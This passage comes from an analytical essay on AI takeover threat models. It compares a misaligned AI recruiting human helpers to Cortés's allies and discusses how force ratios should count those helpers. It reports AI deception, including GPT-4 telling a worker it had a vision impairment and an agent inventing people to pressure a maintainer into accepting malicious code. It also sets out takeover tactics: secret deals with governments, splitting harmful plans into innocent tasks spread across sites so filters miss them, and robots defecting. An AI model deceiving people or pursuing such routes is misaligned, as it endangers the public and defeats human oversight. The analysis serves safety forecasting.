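A promise also needn't be very believable to work if the helper thinks the AI will probably win anyway. Suppose there is a chance t of a takeover if a person refuses to help, and t + d if the person helps. Let L be what that person would lose from a takeover, G the value of the special treatment on offer, and k the chance that the AI keeps its word. Leaving aside conscience and the risk of getting caught, helping pays if

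(t + d)kG > dL.

If k is only 1/10, t is 1/2 and d is 1/100, a person is better off helping unless their loss from a takeover would be more than about five times the value of the special treatment. If k is the same but t is 0, meaning the AI can't win without this person, and d is 1/2, they are better off helping only if their loss would be less than a tenth of that value. A minor recruit could therefore accept an offer that a head of government with the only suitable data centres ought to refuse. The lake cities were in roughly the minor recruit's position in 1521, since Cortés could probably have won without any single one of them.

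Miller thinks an AI might keep its promises to build a reputation for treating its friends well, and he cites the long-term benefits that Spain gave its allies. But Spain's record is mixed, since Huejotzingo fared much worse than Tlaxcala. An AI that had beaten everyone would also lose this reason to be fair, because it would have no one left to impress. Others might remain for a long time, though, if there were several rival groups of AIs, as Miller imagines.

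The allies also had protection that an AI's helpers might lack. Patel observed that colonisers usually have a reason to keep the local people alive, because much of a colony's value lies in its population. Tlaxcala could bargain because Spain wanted its maize, labour and settlers. An AI with enough robots would want none of these. Shulman imagines AIs with a compact set of machines that could rebuild an industrial economy from scratch. Such AIs could survive a war that killed every human, though he calls this an extreme technological demand. Until an AI could do without people, its helpers would have some bargaining power. Afterwards they would depend on its goodwill, and might be treated worse than Huejotzingo was.

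### Would people unite against a non-human power?

People might not drop their quarrels to unite against an enemy that isn't human. Hassig pointed out that the peoples of Mexico did not see themselves as one side, even against invaders from across the ocean. The shared identity that seems obvious now came later, largely because Spain ruled them all.

People today are better placed in one respect. They already think of themselves as human, can talk to each other across the world, and have been discussing AI takeover for years before any has happened, whereas the Tlaxcalans had no such warning about Spain. Majority support for banning artificial sentience also suggests that an AI seeking power would face considerable public hostility from the start.

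Shulman thinks it is plainly in the interest of the United States, the European Union, Russia and China to prevent AIs from overthrowing them all, but he fears that distrust will stop them from cooperating. Cooperation would also have to be almost universal. If each of the United Nations' 193 member states independently had a 1% chance of accepting an AI's offer, the chance that at least one would accept is about 86%. The same low odds for each government make secrecy hard for the AI, because it might have to approach dozens of others to find the one willing government, and any of them could raise the alarm. Many of the governments most likely to accept would also have little computing power to offer.

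Miller thinks people might defeat the first AIs that tried to take over, since an AI racing against its rivals could attack too soon, as Cortés nearly did. He suggests that defenders could exploit differences between the AIs and their human allies. The Mexica tried something similar in 1520 when they offered Tlaxcala peace, but the offer came too late, after decades of war and blockade.

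## Could people work for an AI without knowing it?

People have already done small jobs for AI systems without knowing it, sometimes in tests. An unknowing helper is someone whose work serves an AI's aim without their knowing who the work is ultimately for, or what the aim is. Such a helper needs no grudge, fear or belief about the future, because nobody asks them to take the AI's side. They also can't leak a plan they haven't been told about.

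A person helping an AI can be ignorant in any or all of three ways. They may not know that they are working for an AI, perhaps because it writes under a human name. They may be wrong about what it wants, even if they know it is an AI. And they may understand their task completely without knowing how it fits into a larger plan, like a locksmith who installs a lock without knowing what the owner will keep behind the door.

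The conquest of Mexico is a poor model for people who don't know whom they are working for. The Tlaxcalans knew the Spaniards well, having fought them before joining them. Even the labourers who dug the canal at Texcoco could see that it was for thirteen warships.

The conquest of Mexico is a fair model of people helping without knowing the long-run result. The allies knew they were helping to destroy the Mexica, but not that they were helping to found New Spain. Cortés didn't know how it would turn out either. A misaligned AI might know its long-run aim from the start and hide it, which would leave its helpers worse informed than the Tlaxcalans were.

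The largest group of unwitting helpers could be people who know they are working with an AI but don't know its aim. In Shulman's central scenario, people build data centres and robots for AIs that appear loyal, so millions of them could be helping a takeover without knowing it. There is no confirmed case of this, and one would be hard to recognise because an AI that hides its aim well looks the same as a loyal one. The documented cases mostly involve people who did not know they were dealing with an AI, or did not know what a task was for.

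### The GPT-4 worker test

The best-known case dates from before GPT-4's release in March 2023, and humans did more of the work than most retellings suggest. ARC Evals, a research group that later became METR, was testing whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and keep itself running without help. The transcript in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* starts with a prompt instructing the model to hire someone to open an account for it with a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. The researchers also supplied a false name, a debit card with $250 on it, and a login for TaskRabbit, an odd-job site. The model had no browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand and was fairly forgiving when they were unclear.

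The model wrote the advertisement, offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account within about 15 minutes. Then the login page presented another CAPTCHA. The model proposed passing it to a copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. A researcher instead hinted that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved one, and when he received a second, he asked, apparently half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one and told him that it had a vision impairment. He sent the answer, but the puzzle had already expired, and the researchers ended the test.

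GPT-4 made up the excuse without being told to lie at that point, though the researchers had already given it a false name to work under. People supplied the plan, the money and the decisive hint, so the test was weak evidence that the model could recruit anyone by itself.

It is better evidence about the worker. He knew from the advertisement that the task was to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service, which is fairly suspicious. He did most of the job before asking who wanted it, and a one-sentence answer satisfied him.

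### Agents as employers

By 2026, agents could do much more of the hiring themselves. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions, such as sending messages and filling in forms, with little supervision. Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run businesses, let one staff a café. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent advertised for a barista, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. At the company's shop in San Francisco, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers.

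The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes how Luna offered some applicants work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Luna sometimes did not say it was an AI unless the applicant asked. Its one instruction was to make a profit, and nobody seems to have told it to conceal that it was an AI.

Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the workers' pay, so their ignorance had few consequences. Still, an AI agent found staff through the ordinary job site Indeed, and some applicants could have been interviewed without learning that the interviewer was an AI. The human allies Karnofsky describes, who would rent property for an AI, might start out as applicants like these.

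A human-run fraud shows how many people can mistake an AI for a person. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported on a studio in China that ran more than 20 versions of a dating app. According to CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’*, about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas, although the service advertised itself as fully human. In two weeks of April, more than 4,700 personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. The operators instructed the personas never to admit they were automated. When users wanted to see a face, gig workers took the video calls.

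The users were victims of the fraud and did no work for it, but deceived people can also be persuaded to act. *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans* (Gaetano, 2026) describes an experiment on romance scams in which bots got people to install a suspicious app 46% of the time, compared with 18% for human persuaders. A misaligned AI could also divide the work as the dating network did, handling the text itself and paying someone to appear when a real person was needed.

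### RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, offers that kind of service directly to AI agents. Through software, an agent can search for people by skill and location, post a task, choose a worker and arrange payment. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles. Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* points out that the number of profiles doesn't show how many people have earned money.

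Most of RentAHuman's customers appear to be human, and its founder, Alexander Liteplo, says so in an interview with Pérez Colomé (*Hire a human*, 2026). YeckehZaare (*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, 2026) examined 779 task listings collected on 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Of these, 676 were labelled "human", 72 had a label naming an agent or bot, and 31 were ambiguous. The 72 came from only 20 displayed names. Users or the platform choose the labels, and outsiders cannot verify them.

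Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, looked instead at how each listing reached the site. About a third of the listings they downloaded in February (99 of 303) had come through channels meant for software. Nearly all of those carried the label "human", so YeckehZaare's 9% could easily be too low. But people can also post through these channels, and Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out a human behind any particular listing. Their stronger evidence is that some accounts posted faster than a person plausibly would, including one that posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds.

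That shows automation, but not that an AI decided for itself to hire someone. The closest things to independent action in the February data were odd. One account, writing as an AI that needed a body, offered $90 for a robot shell design. Another, apparently a coding assistant, advertised software and design subtasks, perhaps without its user's knowledge.

Workers are no better able to tell. iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026), drawing on reporting by El País, mentions four registered workers, none of whom had received a job from an AI. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it, and the listing gave no reason. Workers can also make the opposite mistake and attribute a human's idea to an AI. Someone in Budapest earned $70 for standing in a square for two hours with a sign saying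 that an AI had hired them, but the customer was an artist, Peter Weiler, who was trying out the site.

The jobs are cheap and attract many applicants. In the February sample, the median price was $25 per worker and the median listing had 29 applications. Very few applicants got work, because customers had filled only 0.8% or 2.4% of the 12,049 places offered, depending on which of Mehta and Deshkumar's inconsistent totals is right. One applicant followed an Instagram page for a listing and sent proof, but the customer never accepted the application or paid. Rival sites were almost empty when YeckehZaare checked them in May and August.

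There is little sign so far of AIs employing people on a large scale through such sites. But many people have signed up to run errands for strangers, including AIs, and they often have to reveal more about themselves than the customer does. About 31% of the listings in YeckehZaare's sample asked for proof of identity. A misaligned AI using the site could learn a worker's name, face and whereabouts while the worker learned only a display name.

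### Tasks that look harmless

In any economy that divides labour, many people work without knowing the larger plan. Companies that sell AI assistants already use such workers. One such company, Duckbill, splits customers' requests into small subtasks and passes them to people when software can't do them reliably, according to Vesti.bg's *Зад вашия AI агент все пак може да стои човек*, which relays a CNBC report. The purpose is usually something like booking a doctor's appointment. Nobody needs to deceive the person who makes the phone call, because that person has no reason to hear the rest of the plan.

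A misaligned AI could divide a harmful plan in the same way. Mehta and Deshkumar found seven listings that asked people to phone a particular public library and send the answers to an address where software collected them. This may well have been a harmless test, but a caller could not have told it apart from the early stages of a fraud.

Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple rules for spotting abusive listings, such as flagging requests to create accounts in bulk. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with only one false alarm. That result probably overstates the rules' accuracy, because they wrote the rules after labelling the same 303 listings. They also count 51 of the flagged listings as correct catches, but their six categories of abuse contain only about 35 listings in total. They concede that a careful customer could reword a request to avoid being flagged.

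Better filters on wording would not help much with a plan in which each step looks innocent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, argues that filters on these sites have to consider combinations of innocent-looking steps.

Renting a storage unit, collecting a parcel and plugging in a computer are all unremarkable by themselves, so a filter would have to assess what several listings could achieve together. An AI could spread the listings over several sites so that no single filter checked them all.

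According to Clubic, RentAHuman's terms make the customer responsible for whatever their agent does. But if an AI had escaped its developers' control and was spending stolen money, there would be no customer, and a worker or a court would have nobody to hold responsible.

### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to trick someone into helping it, though nobody had told it to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running 122 attempts at a cybersecurity challenge. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. AISI's *Incident Report*, released in August, describes the most serious sequence, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, to which anyone can propose changes. The agent invented several people and used them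 to press the project's maintainer, who approves changes, to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

AISI staff had set the challenge, allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. They had given the agent no instructions about whether to deceive people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led agents to wrongly believe that they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope, but similar behaviour occurred in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. AISI is unsure how far the agent understood that its targets were real, and found no evidence of real-world harm.

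Humans contributed much less than in the GPT-4 test, since nobody supplied a false name or suggested approaching a person. The agent didn't need to recruit or pay anyone. It needed one approval from someone whose ordinary job was to give approvals, and that approval could have put its code on many other people's machines. An unknowing helper can be valuable because of their position, even if the help takes only a minute.

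One refusal is weak evidence of how often such attempts would fail. If each maintainer independently had a 95% chance of refusing, an agent that approached 20 of them would have about a 64% chance of at least one approval. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. But attempts leave traces, so GitHub, which hosted the project, could remove what the agent had left behind and warn the people it had contacted.

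An AI can appear to recruit people without trying to. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. According to PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police*, the model was following instructions to make up sample tasks on random webpages and carry them out. Its list of forbidden actions didn't mention submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so no detective saw it. If a detective had followed it up, the AI would have caused that work, but according to Anthropic it wasn't trying to get anything from the police.

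### Saboteurs and laptop hosts

Human organisations provide better evidence of what hired strangers can do over several years. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, people acting for Russian intelligence have used messaging apps, especially Telegram, to hire saboteurs in Europe. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, counted 12 suspected Russian attacks in Europe in 2023 and 34 in 2024, though hired amateurs did not carry out all of them.

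Pay varies widely. Members of a ring that a Polish court convicted in December 2023 started with jobs such as graffiti, reportedly for a few dollars each, and later hid cameras beside railways that carried aid to Ukraine. A Ukrainian teenager who set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius in 2024 had been promised €10,000 and a used BMW. Starting with trivial jobs lets the sponsor find out who is reliable, and someone who has already broken the law has a reason not to go to the police.

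An organiser can also know who the sponsor is when the people he recruits do not. In March 2024 a group of men burned a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine, causing about £1 million of damage. Dylan Earl, who organised the attack, knew he was dealing with the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Prosecutors used national-security law against Earl and one associate, but charged the men who went to the warehouse only with arson. Earl's contact complained that he had acted too early and refused to pay him in full. Police arrested Earl within weeks, and in October 2025 a judge sentenced him to 17 years in prison.

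These cases don't give a reliable failure rate, because jobs nobody traced to Russia never reach a court as sabotage. But they suggest that amateurs are easy to find and hard to control. Most of the amateurs knew they were committing a crime, even when they didn't know who it was for, so they were more like ordinary hired criminals than like the worker in the GPT-4 test.

North Korea has placed IT workers in remote jobs at American companies under stolen or borrowed identities. The employers sent laptops to homes in the United States, where paid hosts plugged them in so that the workers could log on from abroad and appear to be in the country. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected "laptop farms" in 16 states.

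Christina Chapman ran one of them from her home in Arizona for about three years. According to the Justice Department, it helped workers get jobs at more than 300 companies and brought in over $17 million. In July 2025, a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison and ordered her to pay $176,850 and to forfeit other money. If she earned close to $176,850, her share was about 1%. She pleaded guilty to fraud, so she was not simply deceived, but it is less clear when, or whether, she understood that the workers were North Korean.

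This is perhaps the closest human parallel to an AI's needs, because the principal could do the skilled work remotely and lacked only a local address, a plausible identity and someone to plug in a machine. In February 2026, RentAHuman carried advertisements for a related service. One offered $60 an hour to a native English speaker who would pose as someone else in job interviews and daily meetings. Mehta and Deshkumar treat the likely customer as a human fraudster, but an AI looking for a job under a false name would need the same help.

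### What unknowing helpers are worth

Hired strangers are cheap enough that an AI could pay several people to do the same job in case one failed. Suppose a plan has m separate tasks, each worker completes a task with probability s, and the AI hires r people for each. If failures are independent, the chance that every task gets done is

[1 − (1 − s)ʳ]ᵐ.

If a plan has ten tasks and each worker succeeds 80% of the time, hiring one worker per task gives the plan about an 11% chance of success. Hiring three per task raises that to 92%. At RentAHuman's February median of $25, the cost rises from $250 to $750.

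Hiring more people also raises the risk of exposure, as it does with knowing helpers. If each of thirty workers has a 2% chance of reporting the job, the chance of at least one report is 45%. But each report would reveal much less than a knowing helper's. If only one report in ten let the authorities work out the plan, the chance of exposure would be about 6%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the website's own staff, who can see all the listings from one account, as Mehta and Deshkumar did, and notice a pattern that no worker could.

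Hiring people at low pay also has limits. At $25 a day, the 400,000 days of labour that went into the canal at Texcoco would cost $10 million, which a capable AI might be able to steal or earn. But thousands of people digging for weeks would attract journalists and inspectors, and somebody would ask who was paying. Strangers hired online are therefore most useful for tasks small enough that nobody asks who is paying. This limit is weaker inside governments and companies, where people routinely do large jobs for superiors they rarely meet. An AI that could forge a superior's instructions, or had legitimate authority to give instructions itself, could get much more done without explaining why.

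Unknowing helpers would be least useful in an open conflict. Tlaxcala sheltered Cortés after his defeat in 1520 because it knew him and still wanted the alliance. Someone who thought they were working for a property company has no comparable reason to stand by an AI after learning the truth. They might stop work, call the police or destroy whatever they had built. A few might stay for money or out of fear, but they would then be knowing helpers, and the AI would have to bargain with them.

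The work of unknowing helpers could still benefit an AI after they stopped cooperating. A maintainer who approves malicious code cannot recall every copy after learning the truth, and a data centre remains even if its builder regrets building it. An AI that needed soldiers would lose most of its unknowing helpers when the fighting began, but one that needed only computers, accounts and access might already have obtained these with their help.

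## Which human helpers should be counted, and how?

Which human helpers to count depends on what the count is for, partly because no single test of who belongs to a side works for all the people who might help an AI. A forecast of whether an AI could get started should leave its future helpers out of the ratio and treat recruiting them as one of its abilities. An explanation of how it won a battle should count everyone who fought. Neither number helps much in judging who gains from the victory.

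### Five tests of belonging

A person might belong to a side because they contribute to its success, take its orders, share its aim, know what they are doing for it, or stay with it when the conflict becomes open. These tests give different answers for the following helpers:

- a Tlaxcalan captain, such as Chichimecateuctli, who leads his own men at the siege of Tenochtitlan
- a conscripted porter, whose town has to supply carriers because de Soto is holding its chief
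- a state that buys weapons run by an AI it believes it controls
- an errand-runner, who collects a parcel for $25 without knowing that the customer is an AI
- a power-station worker, who keeps the electricity on in a region that includes the AI's data centres

| | Contributes | Takes orders | Shares the aim | Knows | Stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tlaxcalan captain | Yes | When he agrees | Partly | Mostly | Usually |
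| Conscripted porter | Yes | Under threat | No | Mostly | Only under guard |
| State with AI weapons | Enormously | No | No | No | No, but its weapons might |
| Errand-runner | A little | For an hour | No | No | Unlikely |
| Power-station worker | Yes | No | No | No | Perhaps, for other reasons |

**Contribution** includes all five. But if the power-station worker is on the AI's side, so are the people who supply the station's fuel, the farmers who feed them, and much of the rest of the economy. Most of these people would also be on the other side, because the same power station supplies the army bases that might be preparing to shut the AI down. The force ratio would then be meaningless, because it would count the same people on both sides.

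Counting only people whose absence would make a difference doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a power station has 1,000 workers and needs 900. Any one of them could quit without affecting the AI, so none would count. But if 101 quit, the data centres would lose power. Shapley's method avoids this by averaging each worker's contribution over all the orders in which the workers could join, but it measures credit, not the number of people on a side.

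**Taking orders** works as a test for the East India Company's sepoys, who had British officers and British pay. It works less well for the Tlaxcalan captain, since Tlaxcala refused Cortés warriors in 1520 and most of the allies went home in July 1521. It works worst for the state with AI weapons, which thinks it is the one giving orders. The test therefore leaves out the most important helper on the list, while including the errand-runner, who hardly matters. People can also help decisively without obeying anyone, as Mir Jafar did at Plassey just by keeping his troops out of the fighting.

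The result of a **shared aim** test depends on how the aim is described. The Tlaxcalans and Cortés both wanted to defeat the Mexica, but the Tlaxcalans did not want to put Mexico under the Spanish Crown. If that was the aim, the test excludes them and leaves about 900 Spaniards facing the whole city. Similarly, many investors and engineers share an AI's aim if it is to build more data centres, but almost nobody does if it is a takeover. The test is more useful for predicting when an alliance will come under strain. Tlaxcala and the Spaniards had much less in common once the Mexica had lost.

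**Knowledge** separates the captain and the porter from the other three. It matters a lot for assigning blame but not for measuring force, because a server runs equally well whether or not the person who plugged it in knew whose it was. Knowledge also comes in degrees, and if people had to foresee New Spain to count as part of Cortés's side, Cortés himself might not count.

**Staying when the conflict becomes open** is probably the best of the five tests for predicting a battle. It counts most of the Tlaxcalans and leaves out people who would call the police if they learned the truth. But it is hard to apply in advance. Cortés could not be sure of Tlaxcala until July 1520, when he arrived there defeated and its rulers took him in. The test also counts only people, when what they have built may matter more. A state would turn against an AI that betrayed it, but the state's weapons might keep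 working for the AI. The power-station worker might keep coming to work because hospitals need electricity too, and the test would wrongly count this as loyalty to the AI.

### What the Red Cross counts

Lawyers have had to draw similar lines because the laws of war protect civilians from attack unless they take a direct part in the fighting. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published its interpretation of that rule. The ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities* sets three conditions, all of which an act must meet:

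1. **Threshold of harm.** The act is likely to harm one party's military operations or capacity, or else to kill or injure people or destroy things that the law protects from direct attack.
2. **Direct causation.** The act causes that harm in one step, or is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does.
3. **Belligerent nexus.** The purpose of the act is to support one party to the conflict by harming another.

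A civilian who drives ammunition to guns firing at the front almost certainly takes a direct part in hostilities, but one who drives it from a factory to a port does not. Workers in a munitions factory and people who supply an army with electricity, fuel or money also do not take a direct part.

Whether someone participates directly doesn't depend on how much their contribution matters. An army can't fight without food, but the ICRC regards supplying it as indirect participation. One of several lookouts at an ambush takes a direct part even if the ambush would have worked without him.

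The third condition concerns the purpose of the act, not the state of mind of the person doing it, so someone forced to take part can still lose protection. The ICRC makes an exception for people who are totally unaware of their role, such as a driver who doesn't know his vehicle contains a remote-controlled bomb. It reasons that such a person isn't performing an action in any meaningful sense.

By these rules the Tlaxcalan captain clearly takes part. The porter does if he carries crossbow bolts to men who are shooting them, but not if he carries maize between towns, and it makes no difference that he has no choice. The power-station worker does not take part. The errand-runner is much like the unaware driver, and collecting a parcel is usually more than one step from any harm. The state's weapons engineers contribute only indirectly, by building up military capacity, and they think they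 are doing it for their own country. An AI could therefore have a million people working for it, almost none of whom would count as participants.

The rules would also leave out people who only recruit, train, finance or make propaganda for an armed group, since the ICRC says they are not members of it. But on Kokotajlo's account, recruiting allies was a large part of what the Spaniards did well in the conquest of Mexico. An AI that raised money and persuaded people would be doing the same kind of work.

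This is a reasonable way to decide whom soldiers may shoot. If the rules are too broad, soldiers will kill civilians, so the ICRC tells them to presume, when in doubt, that a person is protected. A forecaster has more reason to worry about leaving people out. Even some of the experts the ICRC consulted had doubts about extreme cases, such as a scientist whose knowledge could decide a war, and they mentioned the nuclear weapons experts of the Second World War. The helpers an AI most wanted might well include people like that.

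### What the war datasets count

Researchers who compile datasets of wars have a different problem, which is to record hundreds of conflicts consistently. David Singer and Melvin Small began one of the best-known datasets, the Correlates of War (COW). Sarkees explains in *The COW Typology of War* that a state counts as a participant if it has at least 1,000 armed personnel in active combat or suffers at least 100 battle-related deaths.

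The dataset starts in 1816, but its rules can be applied to earlier wars. Cortés's 904 Spaniards at the muster of April 1521 fall short of 1,000 troops, but they still qualify through their losses, because Cortés admitted to about 150 dead in the retreat from Tenochtitlan. An AI has no troops and cannot die in battle, so on a literal reading it could direct a whole war without counting as a participant.

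When several parties fight on one side, the project classifies the war by which of them did the "bulk of the fighting". Sarkees considers several measures. Counting troops is unsatisfactory because troops can be present without fighting, and counting each party's dead would underrate a state that bombs from a distance and loses few people. The project therefore looks at which party caused the most battle deaths. By that measure, the indigenous allies probably did the bulk of the fighting at Tenochtitlan, as the critics say. So would an AI whose drones did most of the killing, regardless of how many people fought alongside them.

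How to count colonial soldiers depends largely on their political status. Singer and Small originally added the deaths of "native troops" from colonies to those of the state they fought for, so sepoys who died for Britain would count as British losses. Tlaxcalan deaths would count as Spanish losses if the Tlaxcalans were already subjects of Charles V, as Cortés claimed, but not if they were independent allies.

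For wars between a state and an enemy outside the state system, Singer and Small at first left out the enemy's dead because those deaths "often went uncounted or unrecorded". Later versions include them, and significantly more conflicts now qualify as wars of this kind.

Other rules rely more on allegiance. The Correlates of War's *Intra-State Wars Codebook* (2023) counts police and ordinary citizens on the government's side in a civil war if they enter the conflict in its name. Few of Cortés's allies would count under this rule, since the Tlaxcalans fought in the name of Tlaxcala. People who help an AI unknowingly wouldn't count either, because they aren't fighting in anyone's name.

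The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) uses a version of the shared-aim test. A state that joins someone else's conflict counts as a secondary party if it sends troops and takes the same position as the party it supports on the issue in dispute. Tlaxcala would probably count, if we treat it as a state and Mexica power as the issue. UCDP also keeps a separate dataset of outside support to warring parties, divided into ten types, including troops. It would be sensible to record an AI's helpers in a similar way, listing soldiers separately from people who provide money, access or electricity, so that nobody has to convert other kinds of help into a number of soldiers.

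Another approach is to divide a war into pairs of opponents instead of two sides. The Correlates of War Project's *COW War Data, 1816* includes a version that does this for wars between states and applies the thresholds of 1,000 troops and 100 deaths to each pair. The siege would become separate contests between the Mexica and the Spaniards, the Mexica and Tlaxcala, the Mexica and Texcoco, and so on, so nobody would have to decide whose army the besiegers were. But Spain gained control of Tlaxcala without fighting it again, so this outcome would not appear in the record.

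*Warfare, 1500-1816* (Fettweis, 2025), a codebook that covers the period of the conquest of Mexico, has no variable for the members of each side. Fettweis thinks distinctions such as the one between recognised states and nonstate actors have little meaning for most polities of the time. He does record whether an outsider joined a war that had already begun. In Mexico, that outsider would be Tlaxcala if the war was a Spanish one that started in 1519, but the Spaniards if it was a Tlaxcalan one that started decades earlier.

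### Which ratio answers which question

The starting ratio is the right one for judging whether a small actor can get started, because an intruder has to survive with what it has on arrival. Cortés had 500 or 600 men and no allies when he landed. Counting the warriors who joined him two years later would assume the success that a forecaster is trying to predict.

Recruitment still belongs in the forecast, as something the intruder may or may not manage, because the starting ratio alone predicts little. Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, as many as Cortés took towards Tlaxcala, and found nobody willing to help him. A forecast about AI should therefore estimate how many people would help the AI, how soon, and whether anyone would find out first. Errand-runners and power-station workers matter a great deal to that estimate, although the ratio excludes them.

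The coalition ratio better explains why one side won a battle. It should include everyone who fought on the day, whatever their motives and whoever gave them orders. Porters and labourers should be counted separately, for both sides. The ratio also needs a date, because the army Cortés had in June 1521 was different two weeks later.

Neither ratio helps much in judging who gains. Tlaxcala supplied far more soldiers than Spain did, but Spain ended up ruling Tlaxcala. Fettweis defines conquest as the death, absorption or annexation of a polity. Tlaxcala kept its own council and many privileges but lost its independence, so by that definition it was arguably conquered too, despite having fought on the winning side. It is more useful to ask which partner can replace the others, bring in reinforcements and stop the rest from combining against it.

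Much of the argument between Kokotajlo and his critics comes from using a ratio suited to one question to answer a different one. He is mostly asking whether a small force can get started, so the allies of 1521 don't belong in his ratio. They do belong in the critics' ratio, because the critics are mostly explaining the fall of Tenochtitlan.

Karnofsky says on Cold Takes that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. His claim is about an open conflict, and it puts every human on the same side. If a tenth of humanity sided with the AIs, this comparison would overcount the human side and undercount the AI side.

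### Counting recruitment twice

The starting ratio treats allies as a result of the intruder's ability, and the coalition ratio treats them as part of its strength. Either ratio is fine, but using both in one calculation counts the same people twice.

Suppose 1,000 intruders recruit 40,000 allies from neutral peoples and fight 100,000 enemies to a draw. Assume that one ally is worth one enemy and that strength simply adds up, as in Lanchester's linear law. The intruders' strength can be recorded in two ways:

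- **Recruitment as part of the edge:** 1,000 × 100 = 100,000
- **Allies as separate fighters:** 1,000 × 60 + 40,000 = 100,000

It is a mistake to take the edge of 100 from the first line and add the allies from the second. That gives 140,000, which overstates by 40% the size of the enemy the intruders could fight. Someone makes this mistake if they infer a huge edge from a few hundred men conquering an empire, give an AI the same edge, and then add the millions of people it could recruit.

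Critics can make the opposite mistake. They may count the allies to bring the edge down to 60, then imagine an AI with that edge and no allies. This leaves recruitment out of the calculation and gives the AI a strength of only 60,000.

The second way of recording strength is safer for comparisons with AI because it separates the intruders' fighting ability from local conditions. In a country with fewer grievances, the same 1,000 intruders might find only 10,000 allies, which would make their strength 70,000 instead of 100,000. An edge of 100 would be misleading there because it depends on 40,000 people being willing to join.

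Training and equipment can also be counted twice. If an AI makes its allies' soldiers more effective, as Shulman imagines, the improvement can count toward the soldiers' strength or the AI's edge, but not both. The same applies to the drill the Company gave its sepoys.

### One AI at three dates

An invented example shows how the ratios change. It combines two of Shulman's scenarios (a deal with a foreign government and an automated military that stops obeying) and counts each robot as one soldier.

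| Date | The AI's fighters | Fighters against it | Force ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before recruitment | 0 | 2 million soldiers | 0 |
| With human helpers | 10,000 soldiers | 2 million soldiers and 3 million robots | 1 to 500 |
| After the robots stop obeying | 10,000 soldiers and 3 million robots | 2 million soldiers | 3 to 2 |

Before it recruits anyone, a misaligned AI runs as 300 million copies on its developer's servers and has no robots or human helpers. The country it runs in has 2 million soldiers, about as many as the United States has on active duty and in reserve.

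If each copy counted as a fighter, the AI would outnumber the soldiers by 150 to 1. Cold Takes makes a similar comparison, in which several hundred million copies outnumber US military personnel by more than 100 to 1. But the copies are better understood as a workforce than as an army, because they can't hold a building or stop anyone from cutting the power. They could still contribute to a fight by attacking military computers, an act that the ICRC treats as capable of reaching its threshold of harm.

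If only bodies count as fighters, the AI has none, and no advantage can help, because any multiple of zero is zero. Cortés's 500 men could at least defend themselves on the beach. The AI has to recruit people, gain control of machines, or wait for someone to build them.

In the scenario with human helpers, the AI has made a secret deal with a small foreign government, which supplies 10,000 soldiers who know they are fighting for the AI. Another 500,000 people work in data centres, power stations and robot factories and know nothing about the plan. The AI's own country, afraid of a rival, has ordered 3 million armed robots and believes it controls them.

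Without the robots, the ratio is 1 to 200. If they are counted on the government's side, where everyone thinks they belong, it becomes 1 to 500. Anyone who looked only at the ratio would conclude that the robots had made the country safer.

Adding the 500,000 workers to the AI's side would change the ratio to about 1 to 10. That would be just as misleading, because hardly any of them would fight for the AI and some would sabotage it if they learned the truth.

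**After the robots stop obeying**, the AI is ahead by 3 to 2. Shulman told Patel that a takeover at this stage could simply be people giving an order to a largely automated military and getting no response. Automated factories might have built the robots only a few months earlier. No person has changed sides, but the robots have, so they change both sides of the ratio, as Texcoco did in 1521.

Patel objected that nobody would be naive enough to give a single AI control of every robot. Shulman answered that in this scenario people have already lost control of the software, and that AIs designed the robots' systems and left them open to attack from the start. He also thinks a country with a lead of a year or two could wait to build a robot army, but might take the risk once its rivals were close behind.

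The result depends heavily on how many robots defect. If a share f of them does, and the 10,000 soldiers are too few to matter, the two sides are equal when

3f = 2 + 3(1 − f), so f = 5/6.

The AI therefore needs about 83% of the robots. With half of them, it would be outnumbered by about 2.3 to 1. A government that used several independently built control systems might survive the failure of one, unless the AIs behind them were working together, as Shulman assumes.

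The AI's human soldiers have become almost useless to it. They were its entire army before the robots defected, and now they are about 0.3% of it, with 300 robots for each human. In the Tenochtitlan example, there were 221 allies for every Spaniard, and the Spaniards could not manufacture replacements for them. The AI's human allies could lose their bargaining power in a day, while Tlaxcala still had something to bargain with seventy years after the siege.

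They might not be able to rebel, either. Shulman told Patel that an AI in control of a territory could watch everyone through phones and cameras, and that an insurgency against it would fail.

Workers could keep their bargaining power for longer than soldiers. Suppose the robots still need human mechanics, and without them 1% of the remaining robots break down each day. After n days there are

3,000,000 × 0.99ⁿ

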